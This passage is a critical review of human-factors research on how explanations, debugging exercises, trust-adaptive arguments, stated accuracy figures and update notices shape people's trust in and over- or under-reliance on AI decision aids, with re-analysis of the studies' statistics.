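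The less informative explanation makes both users more confident but barely brings their views closer together. An explanation can outweigh a first impression only if it looks clearly different when the system is wrong from when it is right. A coloured patch over a butterfly's wing may look equally sensible to a novice whether or not the system has named the butterfly correctly.

### How trust changes over time

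Explanations may affect how trust develops even if they don't much affect its final level. In a small case study, *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf, 2016), 15 people used a tool that assigns passages of an interview transcript to categories. Some participants also saw which words and punctuation had led to each choice. Participants could correct the tool, and they rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 at intervals during the 60-to-90-minute task.

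Trust rose and then returned to its starting level among participants who saw explanations, but fell among those who didn't. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest why. Those with explanations talked about how well the tool was doing, and lost trust when they thought its choices had got worse. Those without explanations complained that they couldn't see how it worked. One said, "I just don't understand why it's making the decisions it's making".

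If this pattern holds generally, explanations could keep people using a system long enough to learn how good it is, but the evidence is weak. The paper illustrates each trend with only two participants, chosen because their comments were the most illuminating, although Holliday and colleagues call them representative of their groups. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but with seven or eight people in each, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one and a half standard deviations. The researchers also did not vary when the tool made mistakes, so they could not test whether explanations change the effect of an early mistake.

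In a larger study, *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) gave 171 people a text to study and a quiz on each of seven days. An assistant recommended which parts of the text to read. The researchers had secretly prepared the recommendations, and they deliberately made the fourth one faulty for two of the four groups.

From the first day, one of those two groups could read a general account of how the assistant worked. After the faulty recommendation, this group also got a notice that one of the assistant's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now solved. A button led to more detail, including which passages the assistant should have recommended. The other group got no explanations. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

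| Group | People | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on day 4, with explanations | 46 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Fault on day 4, no explanations | 36 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| No fault, with explanations | 37 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No fault, no explanations | 52 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |

Zafari and colleagues hypothesized that trust would recover more after the fault with explanations than without them, and it did. Trust rose by 11.4 points in a day with explanations and by 3.9 points without them, a significant difference (F(1, 80) = 5.21, partial eta squared about 0.06). They nevertheless conclude that the results do not support the hypothesis, partly because the two groups' ratings on day 5 did not differ significantly (p = 0.19).

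The study is therefore better evidence for explanations than its authors suggest, though it has two weaknesses. The group that received explanations had slightly lower trust on day 4, which left it more room to recover. The notice also told people that the problem was solved, and anyone who believed this had good reason to disregard the fault, whether or not they understood its cause. A group told only that the problem was solved would show how much the explanation itself contributed.

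When the assistant made no mistakes, explanations had no detectable effect on trust (F(1, 87) = 1.64, p = 0.2). Performance also mattered more than explanations in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which reports an experiment where 165 people judged the answers of a classifier that was wrong on 3%, 30% or 60% of the items they saw. The experiment also varied whether people saw explanations in the form of example images.

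In the experiment, trust in the classifier fell sharply between the 3% and 30% error rates and then levelled off. Explanations seemed to change how wrong individual mistakes looked, but they had no significant effect on overall trust at any error rate. So a user might accept an explanation for one error and still keep a low opinion of the system. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of explanations on trust, and it did not vary when the errors occurred.

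### Beliefs that shape how people read explanations

People may also take more from explanations that fit what they already think. The best evidence comes from two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023). Both used local explanations, which showed how much each feature of a case had raised or lowered the AI's prediction.

In the first experiment, 607 people decided whether to lend money to strangers, knowing ten traits of each borrower. Lenders doubled their stake if the borrower repaid the loan and lost it otherwise. Participants made ten decisions on their own and then 20 with an AI's predictions, which came with explanations for some participants. They then judged the first ten borrowers again without help. They got no feedback along the way.

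At first, participants gave the most weight to how agreeable a borrower was. According to the explanations, agreeableness hardly mattered, while competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely. Participants already tended to judge competitiveness and patience that way. After seeing the explanations, they gave 149% more weight to competitiveness and 59% more to patience, even when the explanations were no longer shown. They gave agreeableness 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back to roughly their original weighting.

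The explanations made people's decisions worse. Before any help from the AI, both groups made the more profitable choice about 60% of the time. With help, people who saw only predictions did so 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for people who also saw explanations. A similar gap remained in the last stage (62.7% and 56.5%). The main problem was that people with explanations put too much weight on borrowers' competitiveness. When the AI predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, they refused the loan 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% among people without explanations.

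The second experiment measured beliefs more directly. Before and after pricing eight flats, 153 property professionals estimated how much a flat's city, its balcony and the local share of Green voters added to its price per square metre. Some priced the flats with no help, some with an AI's predictions, and others with predictions and explanations. Those who saw explanations changed their estimates of these contributions by an average of €299. The average change was about €166 in each of the other two groups, so predictions alone had no visible effect on beliefs.

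Bauer and colleagues treat each new belief as a weighted average:

new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

For example, if *a* is 0.75, someone who thought a balcony added €400 and saw an explanation that put it at €800 would settle on €500. The researchers counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both gave the feature a positive effect or both gave it a negative one. Explanations had about 50% more influence on the final belief when they confirmed the original one.

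The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, because under Bayes' rule the weight people give an explanation should not depend on whether they agree with it. This is true if people know how reliable the explanations are, but if they don't, disagreement is a reason for doubt. An estate agent who knows from years of sales that balconies raise prices should be suspicious of a model whose explanations show balconies lowering them. Part of the asymmetry may therefore be sensible.

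Either way, it could preserve a first impression. A user who expects an AI to be wrong may dismiss a sound explanation as a lucky guess, and one who expects it to be right may overlook a poor explanation. This is an analogy, because Bauer and colleagues studied beliefs about borrowers and flats, not the AI's quality. In the lending experiment, people with and without explanations expected the AI to be about equally accurate (71.8% and 70.6%), even though they used its predictions differently.

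When the property professionals held a belief with low confidence, it made no difference whether an explanation confirmed or contradicted it. Someone who has seen three outputs from a new system should not be very sure how good it is. If opinions of an AI work like beliefs about flats, explanations should have more influence in the first few minutes than later.

### Feeling informed

An explanation can also make people feel that they understand a system when they do not. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. After trying to explain how bicycles or tides work, people tend to rate their own understanding lower than they did before.

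Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion among users of AI explanations. They ran one study with 40 participants, whom they observed, and another with 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would default. Shading showed how much each detail, such as the borrower's credit history, contributed to the prediction.

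Participants had to work out from these local explanations how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it, which Chromik and colleagues take as evidence of the illusion. The researchers suggest that people build general rules from a few cases and notice the inconsistencies only when they have to apply those rules. Shading also doesn't show how details combine. A low income might count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, depending on the rest of the application.

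A fall in self-rated understanding does not show how much people understood, because a hard test can lower the confidence of someone who knows the material well. But the kitchen-video experiment, which did measure understanding, supports the same conclusion, since explanations raised some people's confidence without improving their predictions.

An illusion of understanding could help preserve a first impression, good or bad, because a user who feels they know how the system works has less reason to keep testing that belief. The loan studies did not track participants' opinions of the model over time, so they do not show whether this happens.

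### Whether people read explanations at all

Explanations cannot correct an impression if people don't read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare different forms of explanation, but found that participants often barely looked at the explanations.

One study analyzed predictions by 283 people about whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the AI's reasons as highlighted data, a bar chart or text, with the same information in each format. Participants did not learn which predictions were correct.

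Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it. That figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

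This habit saves time, but if the user and the AI make the same mistake, the user sees that they agree and is unlikely to read the explanation that might reveal the mistake.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a chart and 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation. Spillner and colleagues write that people were 4.9 and 6.5 times "as likely" to switch, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of people switched without an explanation, odds 6.5 times as high would mean that about 74% switched with a text. For people with experience of AI, the same model implies an odds ratio of only about 1.8 for texts.

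Explanations are useful only if people switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The table shows how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them.

| Participants | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All conditions, including none | 48% | 34% |
| No experience of AI | Text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience of AI | Text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
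| Experience of AI | Bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

For people without experience, texts were about as persuasive when the AI's suggestion was wrong as when it was right. This resembles the uninformative explanation in the Bayesian example, which makes everyone more confident but does little to separate good outputs from bad ones. Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, but they would have scored about 73% by always accepting them.

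However, the researchers did not test all the forms of explanation under the same conditions. People who saw either highlights or no explanation were in a first round, where the researchers had scripted the AI's suggestions. Those who saw texts or charts were in a second round, which used a working model. Differences between the systems or between the people in each round could account for some of the extra switching. The split by experience is also only descriptive.

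Other research also suggests that fluent text persuades people whether or not it is right. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed an assistant more readily after a conversation than after a bare answer. The researchers note that conversation could help people judge an adviser's competence, or mislead them through rhetoric and appeals to authority. *Adjust for Trust* cites earlier work finding that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely.

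People's existing trust may also affect what they read. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI and could consult its explanations and the evidence. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more, although this relationship was weak, and the evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

If trust drives these choices, a good first impression leads people to consult the AI's explanation of its answer rather than the evidence that could contradict it. But these are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who reads the evidence and finds an error has good reason to trust the AI less.

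### Explanations of errors

Most of these studies tested explanations of why a system gave an answer. Explaining why it makes mistakes could do more to repair a bad impression. If users know that a classifier fails on blurred photographs, they have little reason to judge how it will handle sharp ones by three early failures on blurred ones.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes experiments with a decision aid that made either half as many errors as people working alone or twice as many. After seeing it make errors, participants distrusted even the reliable version and relied more on themselves. They relied on it more when told why it might err. Together with the faster recovery in Zafari and colleagues' study, this suggests that explaining failures can restore lost trust.

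The trust that an explanation restores may not be deserved. Users benefit from relying more on an aid that makes half as many errors as they do, but not on one that makes twice as many. A good explanation of an error should therefore increase reliance only in cases that the error does not affect. To test this, researchers would have to measure reliance separately for cases where the aid is strong and cases where it is weak.

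Explanations might also undo undeserved trust by exposing an error as it happens. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) studied this with mazes. In one condition, the AI suggested an answer for a 25-by-25 maze and explained it with highlights on the maze. Checking whether a highlighted route runs through a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze, so people have more reason to do it. Few explanations of medical or legal predictions are this easy to check.

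The maze experiments were designed to keep trust from affecting the results. Vasconcelos et al. gave participants practice with the AI first, because people in pilot tests behaved erratically until they got used to it. They also withheld information about its accuracy and avoided giving it human qualities. These are good choices for studying the effort of checking, but they remove much of what a study of first impressions would need to measure. The experiments can support the claim that explanations reduce over-reliance, but they don't show that this happens in people who already have a high opinion of the system.

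### Global explanations before first use

In theory, a global explanation given before the first output should make early luck matter less. Suppose a developer tells users that a system was right in 40 of 50 test cases, and they give those cases the same weight as their own experience. The unbiased user's formula then gives them a starting estimate of 79%. Five errors in a row lower it to 72%, and five successes raise it to 81%. Without the test results, the same outputs would give estimates of 14% and 86%. The test results therefore shrink the gap between a bad start and a good one from about 71 percentage points to 9.

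This works only if users believe the figure and it applies to their own tasks. If the system performs much worse on their tasks than in the tests, the same information makes them slow to notice.

Zafari and colleagues tested one kind of global explanation, a description of how the assistant worked. People who could read it rated their trust at 86.2 after the first day, compared with 85.0 for people who could not (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about −3 to +5 points, so any average effect on early trust was small. Access to the explanation did not noticeably reduce the loss of trust after the later fault either. Trust fell by 10.5 points in the group with access and by 8.9 in the group without.

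But that explanation described how the assistant produced its recommendations, not how often or where it failed. Participants could also choose not to open it, and some said in interviews that they still did not understand the system. An account of the system's strengths and weaknesses might have more effect. It would have given people in the kitchen experiment who encountered the pineapple policy first a reason not to judge the whole tool by it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such an account would reduce the effect of order.

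## Training, warnings and help adjusted to the user's trust

Explaining every output gives the same help to users who trust the system too much and users who trust it too little. Researchers have tried alternatives, such as having people look for the system's mistakes, changing the help as trust rises and falls, and stating the system's accuracy in advance. Help that depends on the user's current trust has the most promising results, though the samples were small. No experiment appears to have tested any of these remedies on people who had already seen the same outputs in different orders.

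### Hunting for the system's mistakes

The exercise in *To Err Is AI!* is based on the idea that people who have looked for an AI's mistakes will judge its later advice more carefully. The 234 participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They judged ten reviews, worked through another eight, and then judged ten more. For the first and last ten, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and answered again. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set, but nobody told participants this.

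In the middle block, 177 participants debugged the AI. They decided whether its advice was right and corrected any misleading highlights, then learned what they had missed. One group saw the four reviews the AI got right before the four it got wrong, another saw the four it got wrong first, and a third saw all eight in random order. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

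The researchers predicted that debugging would improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy and their use of its advice, and that the order of the eight reviews would matter. The results supported none of these predictions. After debugging, people followed the AI less and gave fewer correct answers:

| Measure | All debugging groups | Mistakes-first group |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% → 28% | 39% → 29% |
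| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |
| Final answers correct | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |

Use of correct advice fell by 14 points in the mistakes-first group and by an average of roughly 5 in the other two debugging groups. The researchers warn that showing people a system's weaknesses may anchor them to a low opinion of it, and they advise against starting this kind of training by giving a bad impression.

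The evidence for that advice is weak. When the researchers compared changes in reliance across all four groups, including the one that never debugged, they found no significant difference. Sessions averaged 51 minutes, so people may have been tired by the last ten reviews. The effect of order is just as uncertain. With about 59 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two orders only if that difference was at least about half a standard deviation. At the end, the correct-first group estimated that the AI had been right on 6.1 of the last ten reviews, and the mistakes-first group estimated 5.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +1.1.

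Debugging could also have reduced reliance without any anchoring. Participants found out whether the AI was right only during the exercise, when it was right on half of the eight reviews. Someone who took those reviews as typical would estimate its accuracy at 50%, but it was 80% on the other reviews. Correcting mistakes may also have lowered trust, as Honeycutt and colleagues found when people corrected boxes around faces. Whatever the cause, participants did worse by following the AI less, because they would have got 80% of the reviews right by always taking its advice.

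### Help that changes with trust

In the experiments for *Adjust for Trust*, people answered 30 questions with help from a simulated AI. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose from four diagnoses. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The AI was right 71% of the time, except in a version of the science task where it overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time.

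People's latest trust rating predicted how they responded to the AI next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers based a rule on this pattern. If the latest rating was below 5, the AI added a short argument for its answer. If the rating was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. From 5 to 8, it gave only its answer and confidence. The researchers tested each half of the rule separately and then combined them.

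When users' trust was low, supporting arguments reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. A further experiment applied both adjustments to a real language model, with 30 people in each condition. Under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with the adjustments and 65.1% without them, and over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without.

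Arguments that appeared every time were less useful, and constant supporting arguments made doctors' decisions worse, probably because GPT-4o wrote them to be convincing whether or not the answer was right. Pushing people towards the AI's answer helps those who distrust an AI that is usually right, but harms those who already accept too many of its answers.

These comparisons cover only the moments when trust was low or high. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, but the help can change later trust ratings, so the kinds of people and questions at those moments may differ between conditions. Some people also contributed many more low-trust moments than others. The trends were similar when the researchers first averaged the results within each person, but most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough data to measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

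Waiting may explain part of the benefit, since people who received a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In another experiment, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer alone reduced inappropriate reliance when users' trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers tested only a delay before the AI's answer, with the message "AI is thinking", and it didn't help.

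The rule could counter a bad first impression early. Someone whose trust rating drops to 3 after three errors in a row would get supporting arguments on the next question, before they got used to ignoring the AI. But the rule works the same way whether or not the low rating is deserved. It would encourage the same user to follow an AI that really is bad, and it would do nothing for someone whose rating stays at 6 when the AI deserves a 9. The researchers suggest that future versions compare trust with the AI's actual ability.

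These experiments did not compare early errors with late ones. Participants also learned the right answer and rated their trust after every question. According to the belief-adjustment model, this should lead people to give more weight to recent evidence. A first impression may therefore have been easier to correct in the experiments than in ordinary use.

A commercial assistant would also have to keep asking users to rate their trust. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of the session, and the best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. Asking seems harmless, since people switched to the AI's answer about as often when they rated their trust (48.6%) as when they didn't (49.9%).

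### Stating the accuracy in advance

A developer can try to shape the first impression by publishing test results. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines what happens when people then see the model do better or worse than those results. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in tests, and others had read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 of the 40 cases, they learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

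Before that feedback, people followed the model more if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, and 1.4% after it. These shares depend on squared differences, so the gaps between the groups shrank by only about half.

An unbiased user who trusted the test results would have changed their mind much less. The researchers had tested their models on 500 cases, though participants knew only that the test set was "large". If a user gave each of those cases the same weight as each of the 20 in the experiment, their estimate of a model's accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89%, or rise only from 60% to 61%. If how often people follow a model is proportional to how accurate they think it is, halving the gap means they gave the stated accuracy the weight of about 20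 cases.

Publishing a system's accuracy would then protect users from a bad start less than it should. Suppose people read that a system is 80% accurate and give that figure as much weight as 20 cases of their own experience. Five errors in a row would leave their estimate at 63%, and five successes would leave it at 81%. That gap of about 19 points is still much smaller than the 71-point gap for users who know nothing about the system.

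In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 cases. After people learned that it had scored 55%, the accuracy figure they had read, 60% or 90%, no longer made a detectable difference. They had good reason to doubt the higher figure, since a model that is right 90% of the time would score 55% or lower on 20 cases only about once in 17,000 times.

A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the first 20 predictions but gave everyone the same 20 afterwards. People followed the later predictions more if the model had done better on the earlier ones, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. This shows that a high stated accuracy does not stop people from reacting to poor early performance. The difference between groups isn't an order effect, because they had seen different evidence. The stated accuracy still mattered when the model had scored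 55% on the first 20 predictions, possibly because 50% and 90% are further apart than the figures in the second experiment.

People seem to judge a model against their own performance as well as its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, even participants who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had scored at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions alone before they use a model, so they know how well they do without it. This might have helped in the hotel-review study, where participants expected to do better than the AI but did worse.

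Telling people a model's accuracy can also raise their trust when it shouldn't. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people judging hotel reviews trusted a model more when they saw an accuracy figure, even one of 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Explaining the figure as a frequency almost removed this effect. However, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which studied the same kind of task, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust.

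No replication of Yin and colleagues' experiments seems to have been published since the start of 2025. Their finding that people learn quickly from a model's performance may depend on the feedback screen. In the experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), users rarely learned enough to tell whether low-quality AI systems were common or rare, and they kept relying on them too much or too little. The paper therefore recommends disclosing accuracy and limitations next to the AI's advice, even if that information is incomplete.

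### Which remedies faced an existing opinion

The remedies differ in what people already knew when they received them:

| Remedy | What people had seen first | Compared early and late errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Ten pieces of advice, without learning which were right | Only within the exercise |
| Help adjusted to trust | At least one answer, with feedback | No |
| Accuracy stated in advance | Nothing | No |
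| Feedback on accuracy halfway through | Twenty predictions, without learning which were right | No |

The halfway feedback is the clearest example of information changing an existing opinion. But that opinion came mainly from a number in the instructions, and people may hold more firmly to an opinion based on errors they saw themselves. Help adjusted to the user's trust did act on opinions that came from experience, but it was meant to improve the next decision. The researchers did not test whether it brought the opinions of people whose first experiences were good and those whose were bad closer together.

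### Strengths first or weaknesses first

Tutorials and demonstrations risk over-reliance if they show an AI system's strengths first, and under-reliance if they start with its weaknesses. The kitchen-video experiment seems to favour starting with weaknesses, because people who saw them first made fewer mistakes, though they underrated what the tool did well. The hotel-review paper recommends starting with strengths instead.

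Both recommendations could be right, depending on the system and the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that after seeing strengths first, users accept 90% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones. After seeing weaknesses first, they accept 70% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, 100 outputs lead to these mistakes:

| First examples | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
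|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 8 | 12 |
| Weaknesses | 24 | 6 |

If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, starting with strengths is better because it leads to 20 mistakes instead of 30. Starting with weaknesses becomes better once accepting a wrong output is more than about 2.7 times as bad, as it might be in medicine. If the system is right only half the time, starting with weaknesses is better even when the two mistakes are equally bad, because it leads to 30 mistakes instead of 35.

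In the insect study by Nourani and colleagues, novices overestimated the classifier even when its mistakes came first. Showing a system's weaknesses first would achieve little for users who can't spot errors, unless someone pointed the errors out.

### Mixed first sessions

Designers can avoid this choice by mixing successes and errors in a guided first session. If a system is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, about one user in eight will see four or more errors in the first ten outputs. A guided session could show everyone eight successes and two errors, with the errors spaced apart and each output marked right or wrong. An unbiased user would then estimate the system's accuracy at 75%. The hotel-review exercise also mixed successes and errors, but half of its examples were errors, so it made the AI look worse than it was.

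It is harder to make a training session match the system's accuracy when errors are rare. A system that is right 98% of the time would usually make no errors in ten examples, so including one would exaggerate how often it fails. The designer could include an error anyway, to show what a failure looks like, and tell users how common failures are. Users may still discount a session that the vendor put together.

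Some researchers use examples to teach people when to rely on an AI, as well as how much. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), an algorithm picks examples that represent larger groups of similar cases. Before working with the AI, people make a prediction for each example and receive feedback.

Such training doesn't always help. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports that on one set of questions, people working with an AI were about 75% accurate with or without the training. People in these studies received training before they had an opinion of the system, and the studies did not test whether training reduces the effect of a bad early experience.

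Putting the examples in random order is a weaker safeguard. It prevents the designer from favouring good or bad starts on average, but some users will still get a bad start by chance. With four successes and four errors, as in the hotel-review exercise, one user in 14 would see three errors first. Spacing the errors evenly would protect every user from such a run. The exercise's random-order group did not differ significantly from the fixed-order groups, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

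### Telling users about an update

If users have already formed a poor opinion of a system, a developer could tell them that it has changed. In Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, all participants heard about an update, and their experience with one version of a model had no detectable effect on their trust in the next. Yin and colleagues' participants heard nothing about an update, and the model's early performance affected how much they followed it later. This difference fits the idea that an update notice leads people to start afresh. But it may instead have arisen because people could check the face boxes in Pesenti and colleagues' experiment by eye and could not check the dating predictions in Yin and colleagues' study.

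A notice probably has to match what users then see. In Honeycutt and colleagues' face experiment, people who made corrections were about 0.7 standard deviations more convinced that the system was updating correctly if its accuracy rose than if it stayed the same.

If a notice about a system change persuades experienced users to ignore what they have seen, a few errors in a row would lower their opinion of the system as much as a newcomer's. They may also forget which tasks it handles badly. A notice is therefore useful after a substantial change, especially if it describes the improvements, but harmful after a minor one.

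To test update notices properly, researchers would give people a good or bad first session, tell only half of each group that the system had been updated, and then have everyone judge the same outputs from the improved system. If the notice makes people start afresh, the first session should have less effect on the judgments of those who were told about the update.
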